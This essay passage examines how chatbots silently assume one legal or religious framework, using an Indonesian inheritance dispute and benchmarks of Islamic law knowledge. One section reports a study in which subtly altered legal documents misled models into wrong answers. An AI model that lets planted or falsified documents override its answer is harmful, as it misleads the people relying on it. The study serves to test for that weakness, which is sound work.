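A chatbot uses a silent default when it answers from one system of law or custom without saying that it chose that system or that others may apply. For example, it might list only the Islamic shares of 45, 210 and 105 in a reply to the son, without mentioning the Compilation of Islamic Law, which contains them, or the custom that keeps the field in the clan.

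A chatbot that declares its default gives the same figures but adds that they follow the Compilation, because the religious courts apply it to Muslims, and that adat may treat the field as clan land. The Compilation may still be the wrong default, but the son now knows to ask his uncle whether the field belongs to the clan.

Inventing a rule is a different failure from choosing a legal framework without saying so. If the chatbot tells the widow that Article 180 of the Compilation gives her a quarter, when it gives her an eighth, she can check the text and find the error. The chatbot's answer to the son silently assumes a framework but contains no false statement, so a test that only counts false statements would miss the problem.

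Sometimes one law does apply, and a short answer is best. If the daughter asks which court would hear an inheritance case between her and her brother, who are both Muslims, the chatbot should name the religious court. But if she asks what is rightfully hers, the Compilation alone doesn't settle the question, because her cousins deny that the field was her father's. If the chatbot answered from the Compilation alone, it would be applying one law by default without saying so.

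Questions about ordinary state law raise the same problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on the values that AI should follow, gives the example of a user who asks whether a contract is enforceable without saying where. The model has to assume a jurisdiction, and the paper treats defaulting to US law as an accident of how people build and test these systems.

### A test in English and Chinese

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven language models 60 short prompts about public rules that named no country, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". Each prompt had an English and a Chinese version. Four models came from US developers (Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and three from Chinese developers (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-Chat).

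The researchers also varied the system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer can place before the user's message. They left it out, asked for a helpful and concise answer, or told the model to give only its single best response. The combinations produced 2,520 answers (7 × 60 × 2 × 3).

A bilingual annotator read every answer and labelled it with the country whose rules it used. An answer that referred to the IRS, the US tax agency, counted as American even if it never named the United States. Answers that compared several countries or kept to general principles got separate labels.

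When the models had to give one answer, 74.5% of answers to English prompts used a US framework, and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts used a Chinese one. With no added instruction, the models committed to one country less often in English. The table gives the percentage of answers with each label.

| Instruction | Models from | Prompt language | US | China | Another place | Several places | General |
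|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | US | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| None | US | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| None | China | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| None | China | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| One answer only | US | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| One answer only | US | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
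| One answer only | China | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| One answer only | China | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

Wang and Suresh measure the effect of language by taking the Chinese framework's share of the answers to Chinese prompts and subtracting its share of the answers to English prompts. For the US models with no added instruction, the gap is 42.9 − 0.4 = 42.5 percentage points. The 95% interval is wide, from 17.1 to 65.0 points, presumably because the group contains only four models. But the gap was positive for each of the seven models under all three instructions.

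When the Chinese models had to give one answer to an English prompt, they used a US framework 81.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the US models. A preference for the developer's home country therefore cannot explain these defaults.

The instruction to give one answer had a much larger effect in English than in Chinese. Across all seven models, it raised the share of English prompts answered using a single place's rules from about 28% to about 91%. In Chinese, the share rose only from about 52% to 57%, and it fell among the Chinese models. Wang and Suresh interpret the instruction as a test of what models do when they have to choose, which fits the English answers much better than the Chinese ones.

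One possible reason is that the Chinese prompts contain stronger clues about which country's law applies. They use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and some of their phrases, such as the one for administrative reconsideration, are terms of mainland law. English, by contrast, is an official language in dozens of countries with different laws. A chatbot that applies mainland law to a Chinese prompt may often be right, but not when the user lives in Germany and needs German unemployment rules.

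The study's prompts were short noun phrases. People who ask about their own troubles usually write more and may mention a city or an employer, and a chatbot can ask them a question back. One annotator labelled all the answers, although a second coder relabelled 150 of them and agreed on 83.3%. The study did not measure harm, so it is unknown how many users would notice that an answer relied on the wrong country's law, or lose money because of it.

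The labels also do not distinguish a silent default from a declared one. An answer that began by limiting itself to the United States and an answer that merely referred to the IRS both counted as American. The share of silent defaults could therefore be much lower than 74.5%.

### Errors when the place is known

A chatbot may identify the right jurisdiction but still get its law wrong. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, took 100 problems from a Reddit forum for legal advice and rewrote them to remove any clue to their location. They told three models that each problem had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney, and asked them to answer it, cite a law and summarise that law. Two lawyers looked up the citations.

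The summary did not fully match the cited law in 45% of cases for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some errors were small, such as citing the neighbouring subsection. Serious errors occurred in 24%, 37% and 46% of cases. The lawyers did not mark the legal answer itself, so these figures do not measure how often the advice was bad. The models date from late 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, though the differences between places may well remain.

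Error rates also varied within Sydney. The models were wrong in 39% of their references to the Fair Work Act, Australia's national employment statute. They cited the state's tenancy statute 32 times and made at least a minor error every time. If accuracy drops this much between a national statute and a state one, the models are likely to be even less accurate about a single clan's rules.

Curran and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and found that an answer was less likely to be wrong if the model repeated it in the same wording. Repeating a question could help a user catch an invented rule, but it would not reveal that the model had chosen a legal framework without saying so, because a model can answer 45, 210 and 105 all ten times.

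Questions that involve more than one jurisdiction seem to be harder. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a comparison of legal research tools, tested three specialist products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 questions about US law. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction than on the rest. ChatGPT was the exception and did equally well on both.

One of the 14 questions asked for a survey of all fifty states. One product timed out and another relied on an incomplete summary, while ChatGPT and the lawyers answered correctly but cited weak sources. With so few questions, one complete failure lowers a product's average by about five points, so the 14-point drop is only a rough figure.

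Vals AI also told the participants which jurisdictions to search, so the low scores reflect difficulty in combining laws that had already been identified. In the Minangkabau family's case, a chatbot would first have to detect that more than one set of rules is involved.

### Documents that look authoritative

A user can also change the framework by supplying a document. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) created 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union act affects another, for instance by repealing it. When given the genuine acts, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B answered 92.5% correctly and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 97.5% correctly.

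The researchers then altered the acts by changing dates, the territory that a rule covered, or which of two acts ranked higher, so that the text implied a wrong answer without stating it. Accuracy fell to 13.4% for GPT-OSS and 14.0% for Gemini, worse than guessing among four options. The same models had scored 62.6% and 70.5% without any documents, so the false text often made them miss questions they would otherwise have got right. The prompt had allowed them to disregard material that looked misleading.

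Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority and that the problem is worse in law than in medicine. Their figures only partly support this. On the altered legal texts, the four smallest models did somewhat better, scoring between 18% and 32%, but the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS did no better than the version six times its size. On the altered medical texts, the two GPT-OSS models still answered more than half the questions correctly, but Gemini and the four small models all scored below 20%. It is also unclear how much suspicion to expect from a model, since a lawyer given the same altered act with no way to check it might be misled too.

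In West Sumatra, the son might upload the inheritance articles of the Compilation, and his cousin might upload a decision of the village adat council. Both documents would be genuine. The experiment tested false ones, but it still suggests that a model may follow whatever legal text it is given. If only the son uploads a document, the Compilation could become the framework without anyone having argued for it.

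### Possible causes

Wang and Suresh discuss several explanations for the language pattern but say that their test cannot distinguish between them. A further experiment could check what each explanation predicts.

The simplest explanation for which law a chatbot assumes is its training text. English phrases such as "income tax" often occur near the names of US agencies, and Chinese legal terms often occur near those of mainland institutions, so a model continues with whatever usually follows. Only about 8% of Llama 3's training text was in languages other than English. Curran and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the errors in Sydney. New South Wales has about 8 million people and California has 39 million, so Californians presumably write far more about their law.

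The amount of text may not be the only cause. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London because California gathers much of its law into a few large codes, which may be easier to cite correctly. To test the training-text explanation, researchers could train copies of a small model further on English writing about, say, Kenyan law. If the default for English prompts shifted towards Kenyan law, the text would be at least part of the cause.

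Human feedback could produce the same default later in training, when people rate the model's answers. If many raters are American, they may find answers that use US rules more helpful. With an open model, researchers can run the same prompts on the finished version and the version from before this stage. If the earlier version already favours US rules, feedback did not create the preference, though it may have strengthened it.

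Pressing a model for one answer seems to affect whether it commits to one country's rules more than it affects which country it picks. In Wang and Suresh's experiment, answers in English became far more specific under this pressure but still mostly used US rules. But their instruction both asked for a direct answer and forbade a second one. An experiment that limited only the length would show whether brevity alone makes a model drop the alternatives, which matters because many chatbots are set to answer briefly.

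Hidden localisation, in which a company adds instructions that the user cannot see or adjusts answers to the user's location, cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and Suresh found the same pattern when they ran Llama and the two Qwen models on their own computers, where no provider could add anything. Llama used a US framework in 49% of its English answers and 2% of its Chinese ones. Researchers could test whether localisation adds to the effect by running one open model both on their own machine and through a commercial service, connecting to the service from several countries.

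The wording of the translations is another possible cause. Researchers could test whether the Chinese default depends on mainland terms by having several translators work independently and using traditional characters in some versions. These causes can also reinforce one another, for instance when raters approve of an American answer that the training text had already made likely.

### Religion and custom in the existing tests

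The tests by Wang and Suresh and by Curran and colleagues compare places, as does *CrossLex* (2026), a set of legal questions covering China, California and Germany that counts confusion between jurisdictions as an error. Such comparisons do not help the Minangkabau family much, because the rules they disagree about are all in force in one province. None of Wang and Suresh's 60 prompts concerns inheritance, and their labels do not include religious or customary law. They would probably have labelled an answer based on the Compilation and one based on adat the same way, as belonging to another place.

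No published test appears to record whether a model uses state law or a competing religious or customary law when the user names neither. Tests of Islamic law such as *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) instead measure how well models know and reason about that law.

The closest evidence that chatbots default to a secular framework comes from questions about ethics rather than law. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models 150 everyday questions, such as whether friends may lie to each other. About 8% of the answers contained any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. In a survey of 1,125 Americans, respondents typically thought that answers to such questions might refer to religion.

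The 8% probably overstates how secular the models are. The researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which models and people differed most. One of these is about the age of the universe, and "about 13.8 billion years" seems a good answer even without a creation story. Mentioning a rabbi is also very different from applying Jewish law. The result makes it plausible, but does not establish, that a chatbot would overlook religious rules when the user does not bring them up.

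In *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok write emails from a financial adviser to a client about shares, a house or life insurance. The prompts described each person as Christian, Muslim or Hindu, or gave no religion. Religion never appeared when the prompt mentioned none, but 82% to 88% of all 432 emails contained religious language, depending on the model and the decision. When only the adviser had a religion, the email appealed to that religion in 21 of 27 cases, although nothing suggested that the client shared it.

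"Bias" may be too strong a word for some of these emails, because a person who asks for a letter from a Muslim adviser may want it to sound like one. Assuming that the client shares the adviser's faith is a clearer mistake. Khan and colleagues studied the wording, not whether the recommendation changed, which is the important question for the daughter in West Sumatra. A religious greeting would do her no harm, but if saying "I am a Muslim" lowered her figure from 120 to 105, she would need to know why.

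A model can also respond to a religion that the user never states. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed real conversations from 1,396 people before factual questions, including yes-or-no questions about legal rights. The answers of two open models varied with the traits of the person who wrote the conversation, and religion was among the most influential. In at least one of the five subjects tested, religion and similar traits affected half the questions or more.

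The researchers counted any statistically detectable difference, and with thousands of conversations even a tiny difference can be detectable. They also picked the legal questions on which each model was least certain. The study therefore shows that identity can change a model's answer when the model is uncertain, but not how often it would do so when the answer is clear. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) reports that models respond more or less positively to a possible conversion depending on which religion the user would be leaving and which they would be joining.

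Kearney and colleagues chose questions whose answers should not depend on the user's identity. In the inheritance case, religion is relevant because Indonesia sends Muslims to the religious courts. A chatbot that ignored the son's faith would misinform him about which court would hear a case. But assuming that every Muslim has chosen Islamic law would repeat the mistake of the Greek court in *Molla Sali*, which set aside a Muslim's civil will. A person's stated religion is good evidence of which court may hear a case, but weaker evidence of which law that person wants.

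### A small audit

Researchers could fill this gap with a fairly small test modelled on *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026). *IslamicMMLU* includes 800 multiple-choice questions about Islamic law that don't name a school. Each of the four options is correct in one of the four Sunni schools, so a chatbot's choice shows a preference rather than an error. Different chatbots favoured different schools.

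A similar design with open-ended answers can be used for inheritance, because readers can tell from the figures which framework the chatbot applied, even when it does not name one. In the West Sumatran case, shares of 45, 210 and 105 follow Islamic rules applied to the whole estate, and three equal shares of 120 follow the civil code. If the chatbot leaves the field with the clan and divides the value of the house into 30, 140 and 70, it is following the compromise between Islam and adat.

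The audit could use twelve disputes, six from West Sumatra and six from Western Thrace in Greece. The Greek cases are needed because the Indonesian state applies Islamic inheritance law to Muslims, so an answer based on the Compilation of Islamic Law could reflect either state or religious law. In Western Thrace, by contrast, the civil code applies unless everyone concerned accepts the mufti's jurisdiction. Each prompt would name the place to make the country clear.

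The prompts need to be worded as carefully as the mediator's form in the previous section. *Place Matters* removed clues to place, and this audit would also have to avoid words such as "estate" and "heir". A prompt could say that a man in West Sumatra has died, describe how he came to have the house and the field, list his relatives, and ask what should happen to each property. Every dispute would have four versions.

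| Version | What the user adds | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bare facts | Nothing | Which system the model uses by default |
| Stated religion | "I am a Muslim." | Whether religion changes the result or only the tone |
| Stated religion and a different choice | "I am a Muslim, but I want the field to follow adat." In Greece, the user asks for the civil code | Whether the model treats religion as a choice of law |
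| A question about one court | What would the religious court give the widow if both properties were her husband's? | Whether the model gives a plain answer when one law applies |

The researchers would run the prompts in English and Indonesian for West Sumatra, and in Greek and Turkish for Western Thrace. Much of the Muslim minority in Western Thrace speaks Turkish, so comparing the Greek and Turkish answers would show whether models infer religion as well as country from language. Half the prompts would have no added instruction, and half would ask for a single short answer. Five models would produce 960 answers (12 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 5), close to the 900 that two lawyers checked for *Place Matters*.

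Two coders who know the local rules would read each answer without knowing which model wrote it. They would record which system of law or custom determined the result, whether the answer included a warning that others might apply, and whether the rules it cited exist. These labels separate silent defaults, declared defaults and invented rules. The questions about one court provide cases where it is correct to apply a single law. The coders would also need a label for replies that ask the user a question instead of choosing a system.

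A model may avoid a system because it cannot apply it. In *MAWARITH* (2026), a test of Islamic inheritance problems in Arabic, a commercial model scored about 90% and every open model scored below 50%. The audit would need a separate round in which the prompt names the system and asks for the shares. If a model can work out the customary result when asked but never mentions custom otherwise, it is leaving custom out by default. If it fails in both rounds, the audit cannot show whether it left custom out by default or because it could not apply it.

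The main result would be the percentage of answers to the bare facts that are silent defaults. The study could measure the effect of religion by subtraction, as it does for the language gap. If Islamic shares appeared in 40% of answers to the bare facts and 70% after the user mentioned being a Muslim, the gap would be 30 points. This would not prove that the model did anything wrong, because religion can affect which court has jurisdiction. The coders would have to check whether the answer explained the change. The third version is easier to judge, because an answer that divides the field by Islamic shares does not follow the user's request.

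An even split between legal systems should not be the target. In *IslamicMMLU*, a 25% share for each school would show no preference, since Sunni Muslims regard all four as valid. But a chatbot that silently picked Islamic law for half the families and adat for the other half would mislead every family, even though it would look balanced overall.

The hardest part would be agreeing on the correct results. Adat differs between villages, and a religious judge and a clan elder may disagree about whether the field belongs in the calculation. The researchers should ask each to write out the result under their own rules and keep both versions. If two elders disagree about custom, the researchers should accept either answer or drop the dispute.

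An audit of this size could find only large effects, such as the 42.5-point language gap, and not a five-point difference between two chatbots. Each model would give 48 answers to the bare facts, so a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of at least 14 points either way. The audit also wouldn't show whether users notice when a chatbot chooses a legal framework without saying so. To test that, researchers could show some people the bare figures and others the same figures with their source, then ask both groups whether anyone else might have a claim to the field.

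## How well language models know religious and customary law

A chatbot that never mentions custom may know it and leave it out, or may know too little to apply it. Either is a problem for a mediator. For example, an AI mediator might tell the West Sumatran family that Article 180 of the Compilation gives the widow one eighth, and add that in local tradition land often has special importance for the wider family. The mediator has mentioned both systems and said nothing false, but the son can now cite an article and a fraction, while his cousins have only a vague remark that establishes no right.

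A mediator can also state a precise rule from each system and get one of them wrong. Under adat, the clan never divides land like this field, but the chatbot might say that adat gives each of the sister's children an equal share. That would sound as definite as the son's rule. The cousins could object in a joint session, but if the son had consulted the chatbot alone, he would take the mistake to the family meeting.

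To be even-handed, a mediator therefore needs to know each side's law about equally well, or at least to say clearly which one it knows less well. Equally vague answers about both would also treat the sides alike, but they would not give the daughter the figures she needs. Researchers have tested models on Islamic law in some detail, and the results vary widely by type of question.

### Questions from 38 law books

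For *IslamicLegalBench*, an expert in Islamic law drew 271 questions and answers from 38 legal texts spanning about 1,200 years. The texts represent seven schools: the four main Sunni ones (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), the small Zahiri school, and the Twelver and Zaydi schools of Shi'i Islam. The researchers turned the questions and answers into 718 test items, and OpenAI's o3 model graded the models' answers against the expert's.

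GPT-5 scored highest of the nine models, at 67.65%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 scored between 61% and 66%, and DeepSeek R1 scored 54%. Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick scored just under 50%, and GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.1 8B scored about a third. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek have all released newer models since.

GPT-5's 67.65% is the unweighted average of its scores on thirteen tasks, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers on five of the tasks, after the researchers showed each model some worked examples.

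| Task | Questions | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a named book discusses a concept | 267 | 93.6 | 90.6 | 97.8 |
| Explain the reason for a rule | 63 | 77.8 | 74.6 | 34.9 |
| List the conditions of a rule | 34 | 47.1 | 38.2 | 8.8 |
| Distinguish two similar rules | 21 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Compare the views of different jurists | 5 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 20.0 |

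The largest task is a poor measure of legal knowledge, since the weakest model overall did better on it than GPT-5. The task of comparing jurists is closest to a mediator's work, but it has only five questions. One more right answer on it would have raised GPT-5's overall score by about 1.5 points, so its two-point lead over Claude means little.

The clearest result is that the models explained the purpose of a rule much better than they listed its conditions. This is a problem for a mediator because the validity of a sale or a marriage depends on the exact conditions, and a fluent explanation of the rule's purpose makes a wrong list sound reliable. The models also hardly ever declined to answer. Claude declined most often, at under 4%.

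*IslamicLegalBench* reports that GPT-5 invented material in 21.25% of its answers. This figure overstates how often the model made something up, because the scoring rules count every wrong answer as an invention.

The researchers also asked 51 questions that contained a false statement, to see whether the models would correct it. GPT-OSS accepted 86% of the statements, while Claude and Gemini accepted 8%. The paper's summary says six models accepted more than 40%, but its detailed results show five. Forty-five of the questions misstated a book's author, school or date. One of the other six wrongly said that a marriage requires four male witnesses. The test therefore measures knowledge of legal literature more than resistance to a party's bad legal argument. The son's phrase "my father's field" is also harder to catch than a wrong date, because the claim it contains is disputed rather than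 plainly false.

### Schools that give different answers

Even a mediator who knew all 38 books could not always give one Islamic rule, because the schools of law disagree on some questions. Suppose a Minangkabau man dies while working abroad, and his relatives ask whether they may hold the funeral prayer for him at home, without the body. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools hold that the law provides for such a prayer, but the Hanafi and Maliki schools hold that it does not.

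Jurists in all four Sunni schools know the report that the Prophet performed the funeral prayer for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia, who had died far away. Hanafi and Maliki jurists regard praying for an absent person in this way as a privilege of the Prophet alone. Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists reply that anyone who claims such a privilege needs evidence for it. Sunni Muslims accept all four schools as legitimate, so neither position is a mistake.

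The example comes from FiqhQA, a test in *Sacred or Synthetic?* by Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025). They took 120 questions, mostly about worship, from an encyclopedia of Islamic law and asked models to answer each one according to each of the four schools, in English and in Arabic. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers from the three best models.

| Model | Hanafi, English | Hanbali, English | Shafi'i, English | Maliki, English | All schools, English | All schools, Arabic |
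|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56 | 49 | 41 | 37 | 46 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 42 | 36 | 34 | 41 | 26 |
| Fanar | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 | 28 |

A Hanafi who asked GPT-4o about their own school in English would have received considerably better advice than a Maliki who did the same. Atif and colleagues suspect this is because the web has more Hanafi material. Their answer key may also be more accurate for the Hanafi school, because they knew it best and corrected several of its entries. But a more accurate key should have helped every model, and Fanar, a smaller model built for Arabic and English, did no better on Hanafi questions than on others, so the training text is the likelier cause.

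The drop in Arabic is surprising because the researchers wrote the questions in Arabic and then translated them. It is less severe than it looks, because GPT-4o mostly gave partly correct answers in place of correct ones, and its completely wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%. The grading of Arabic answers was also less consistent.

Language had a larger effect on whether a model would answer. When the prompt told models to abstain if they had any doubt, Gemini abstained on about 90% of the Arabic questions but only 20% of the English ones. GPT-4o answered every English question and got nearly half of them wrong. The test had 48 questions in each language. All the models tested are now old, including the three that did worst, ALLaM 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B. If newer models behave similarly, two relatives who ask the same question in different languages could get different responses,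 one a refusal and the other a confident ruling.

FiqhQA's scoring might also count an answer as only partly correct if it added relevant information, so a model that gave the Maliki rule and then mentioned that other schools disagree could lose marks. This could discourage models from mentioning such disagreements, which a mediator needs to do.

### Where models do well: inheritance shares

Islamic inheritance law is unusually easy to test because it has fixed fractions and definite rules about which relatives exclude others from inheriting. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning*, Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the QIAS 2025 competition. OpenAI's o3 answered 93.4% correctly, Gemini 2.5 90.6% and GPT-4.5 74%. The other four, Llama 3, Fanar, Mistral Saba and ALLaM, scored below 50%. The developers of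 the top three models have since released newer ones.

AlDahoul and Zaki (2025), in *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases*, found nearly the same scores for o3 and Gemini. They also had three models vote, which removes errors that only one model makes. Each model alone was right on about 88% of the final questions, and the majority answer was right on 92.7%.

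The questions came from rulings on a popular website that was presumably in the models' training data, so some of this success may come from memorization. A correct choice also does not guarantee sound reasoning. When Bouchekif and colleagues read the explanations behind 40 correct answers, they found basic errors in more than a quarter of ALLaM's and nearly half of Llama's. Llama also cited a nonexistent Qur'anic verse to support one wrong answer, and an invented verse could do more damage in front of a religious family than a wrong fraction.

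*MAWARITH* removes the answer options and grades each step of the calculation. A model must identify the relatives who inherit, assign their fractions, decide whether the fractions need adjusting because they add up to more or less than the whole estate, and work out the final shares. At the first step, five of the six models identified exactly the right heirs in fewer than 25% of cases, often because they added distant relatives whom closer ones exclude. Llama 3.3, for example, sometimes let brothers and uncles inherit even though the dead person had a son.

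Gemini 2.5 Flash, the commercial model that scored about 90%, got credit for partly correct answers. It got the heirs, the fractions and the adjustment all correct in 372 of 500 cases, or 74%. Even 74% may overstate its accuracy because, as the paper describes the scoring, a share counts as correct if it is within a tenth of the whole estate. The West Sumatran family's house and field are worth 360, so a share could be off by 36 and still pass. The widow's Islamic share is 45, so any figure from 9 to 81 would pass. The daughter's Islamic share is 105, so 120, her share under the civil code, would also be marked correct.

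The family's case is much simpler than most of these, and a current model would probably calculate 45, 210 and 105 easily. That helps the son most, because his claim rests on arithmetic, which the best models do well. The cousins' claim depends on who manages the land, how the dead man came to hold it and what the clan owes its members, which can't be worked out with a formula.

### "The Islamic position" as a silent default

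High scores on inheritance partly reflect how the researchers dealt with disagreement among jurists. The answers in *MAWARITH* follow the majority view. In one worked example, a person leaves a grandfather, brothers and sisters, and four great-granddaughters. The great-granddaughters take two thirds, the grandfather takes one sixth, and the siblings share the remaining sixth. But jurists have long disagreed about whether siblings inherit alongside a grandfather. Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, held that a grandfather excludes them, just as a father would. On that view, he takes a third and they take nothing. A model that gave this answer would lose marks, even though the answer follows a major school.

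Bouchekif and colleagues report that all the models they examined gave the majority opinion on disputed points. When asked whether a mother may favour one of her children in inheritance, Gemini answered that nobody may change the shares. The researchers thought a better reply would also have mentioned the view of Ahmad ibn Hanbal, who allowed parents to give more during their lifetime to a child who was poor or ill. When asked for the Maliki rule on an heir whose sex is uncertain, Gemini gave Shafi'i reasoning. The paper gives examples of this pattern but does not count how often it occurred. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found more variation, with some systems acknowledging disagreement among jurists and others giving simplified or overconfident answers.

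When Islamic jurists disagree on a question, a chatbot that reports "the Islamic position" has chosen one view without saying so, even if it has told the user that it is applying Islamic rather than civil law. Taking a vote among several models would make this worse, because if they all default to the majority view, that view will win every time.

A short answer is still right when the schools agree or when a state has already chosen between their rulings. The Compilation settles many such points for Indonesia's religious courts, so a mediator in West Sumatra need not list four schools' views before stating the widow's one-eighth share. Minority opinions should not all receive equal space either. It seems enough to name the school or code behind an answer, and to mention another view if it would change what someone receives or if a party follows it. Abdelaal and colleagues included 820 questions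 that ask for a named school's ruling, which is a fairer test of this skill than asking what Islam says.

### Newer models and three professors

More recent results are better. *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces IslamicTurathBench, a test of 3,465 questions in Arabic from 35 classical and modern works. Law is one of its seven subjects. The researchers tested ten systems between December 2025 and March 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.889 out of 1 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.826. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 scored about 0.77, as did one Arabic model, ALLaM 34B. Two systems built for Islamic questions scored about 0.75. Google and OpenAI have since replaced Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as well.

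The ten systems averaged 0.84 when they could read the relevant passage, 0.81 when they had four options to choose from, and only 0.57 when they had to answer from memory. People who consult a chatbot seldom supply the passage or the options. When GPT-5.1 answered from memory, its stated confidence exceeded the quality of its answers by about 25 points out of 100.

Three professors of Islamic studies answered 148 of the questions without looking anything up. They scored 0.754 overall, against 0.900 for Gemini on the same questions. From memory alone the two were almost level, at 0.748 and 0.771, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.667. The professors had to answer on all seven subjects, including those outside their specialities. They did worse when given a passage than without one, which suggests that the grading rewarded long and complete answers as well as understanding. Gaben and colleagues used a Gemini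 model to help draft the questions and Gemini and GPT models to grade the written answers, which may have favoured those two families. Even so, the best models now seem to know classical Islamic scholarship about as well as a good generalist.

Models may still know some schools of Islamic law better than others. All six law books in the test appear to belong to the Shafi'i school, which most Indonesian Muslims follow, so the result is more encouraging for the son in West Sumatra than for a Maliki in Morocco.

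### Mixed law and other religious traditions

The survey *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025) describes MizanQA, a Moroccan test in Arabic with about 1,700 multiple-choice questions from law exams. Some have more than one right answer. According to *IslamicLegalBench*, the questions combine Maliki law, French-influenced civil law, and custom.

This test is closer to the Minangkabau situation than a test of Islamic law alone, since a candidate has to know which source of law governs which question. But each exam question has a correct answer because the Moroccan state has already decided how those sources relate to each other, which in Griffiths's terms is weak pluralism. A model could answer every question correctly and still be no help to two people who dispute the state's right to decide this.

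Results for Islamic law do not necessarily apply to other traditions, because authority works differently in each. Catholic canon law has official codes and a single supreme legislator, so a test of it could resemble an exam on state law. Jewish law preserves centuries of argument, and communities follow different authorities. Ashkenazi Jews traditionally avoid rice at Passover, for example, while many Sephardi Jews eat it. A test question about Jewish law would therefore need to name a community.

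Two schools of classical Hindu law differ on whether a father was free to give away ancestral property. In the Mitakshara school, a son acquires an interest in the property at birth. In the Dayabhaga school, which prevailed in Bengal, he acquires nothing until his father dies. Modern Indian statutes have changed much of this, so a test of language models would also have to separate the statutes from the older texts.

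Official versions of African customary law can be outdated, as Justice Langa described in *Bhe*. A model that has learned the textbooks perfectly might tell a widow that she cannot take over her husband's land, even though widows around her already do. A test based on the same textbooks would count that answer as correct.

### Law that people mostly do not write down

Much customary and Indigenous law leaves little text for a model to learn from. Some Indigenous nations publish statutes and court decisions, which a model can read like any others. But where elders keep the law in memory and apply it case by case, the written accounts are often by outsiders, such as colonial officials and anthropologists.

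A small amount of text about a custom is more misleading when the custom varies from place to place. A model that had read about only one Minangkabau village, where whoever works the land keeps two-thirds of the harvest, might present that share as the adat rule everywhere. A niece whose clan divides the harvest equally would then get a precise but false statement of her clan's rule. Thousands of published rulings would expose a similar error about Islamic inheritance, but the only people who could correct one about a single clan's land may be a few elders who never see the model's answer.

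Transcribing more oral law would not give language models full knowledge of it, because who tells a rule, to whom and on what occasion can be part of the law. Elders also adapt rules to the families before them, and a transcript of what they say omits why they chose those words.

Communities may also restrict who can hear or repeat certain knowledge. In 1976 Pitjantjatjara men persuaded a court in Australia's Northern Territory to stop the sale there of a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford. The book revealed religious secrets that elders had told him in confidence decades earlier, and the men feared the effect on their society if women and uninitiated men read them. A developer who trains a model on every digitised book cannot tell from the text alone that such a restriction exists. Removing what a model has learned from a book is also much harder than withdrawing the book from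 sale.

### Who controls the record

Indigenous data governance is meant to give Indigenous peoples authority over information about them, including their laws. First Nations in Canada use the four OCAP principles: ownership, control, access and possession. A First Nation owns information about itself collectively, controls how others collect and use it, can see it wherever it is held, and preferably holds it physically. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

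These principles differ from ordinary privacy law, which mostly protects individuals. A clan member may be willing to describe the clan's land rules to a chatbot, but under collective control that person's consent would not be enough. Permission for one use would also not cover another. A clan might let a mediator record its genealogy to settle who may work a field, but refuse to let the company keep the recording or train a model on it. The chiefs in Vanuatu raised the same concern when they asked where the facilitators' sheets of paper would go.

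Collecting more custom with the community's permission could remedy models' ignorance of it, but critics can object that this may repeat the colonial harm even if everyone means well. Dutch administrators once used an anthropologist's book to tell the Kapauku what their own law was, and a model could do this faster and in more places. A model trained on one version of adat would give that version to thousands of people, including judges and officials who had never consulted an elder. Families might begin to follow the chatbot's rule, and the clan would find it harder to change its practice.

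The objection is strong, but if developers leave out custom and include only laws with plenty of text, the son's side will keep getting precise answers and his cousins' side vague ones. Some communities may also want a model that can explain their law, for instance to teach young people who have moved to the city, and developers who refused to build one would again be outsiders deciding for them.

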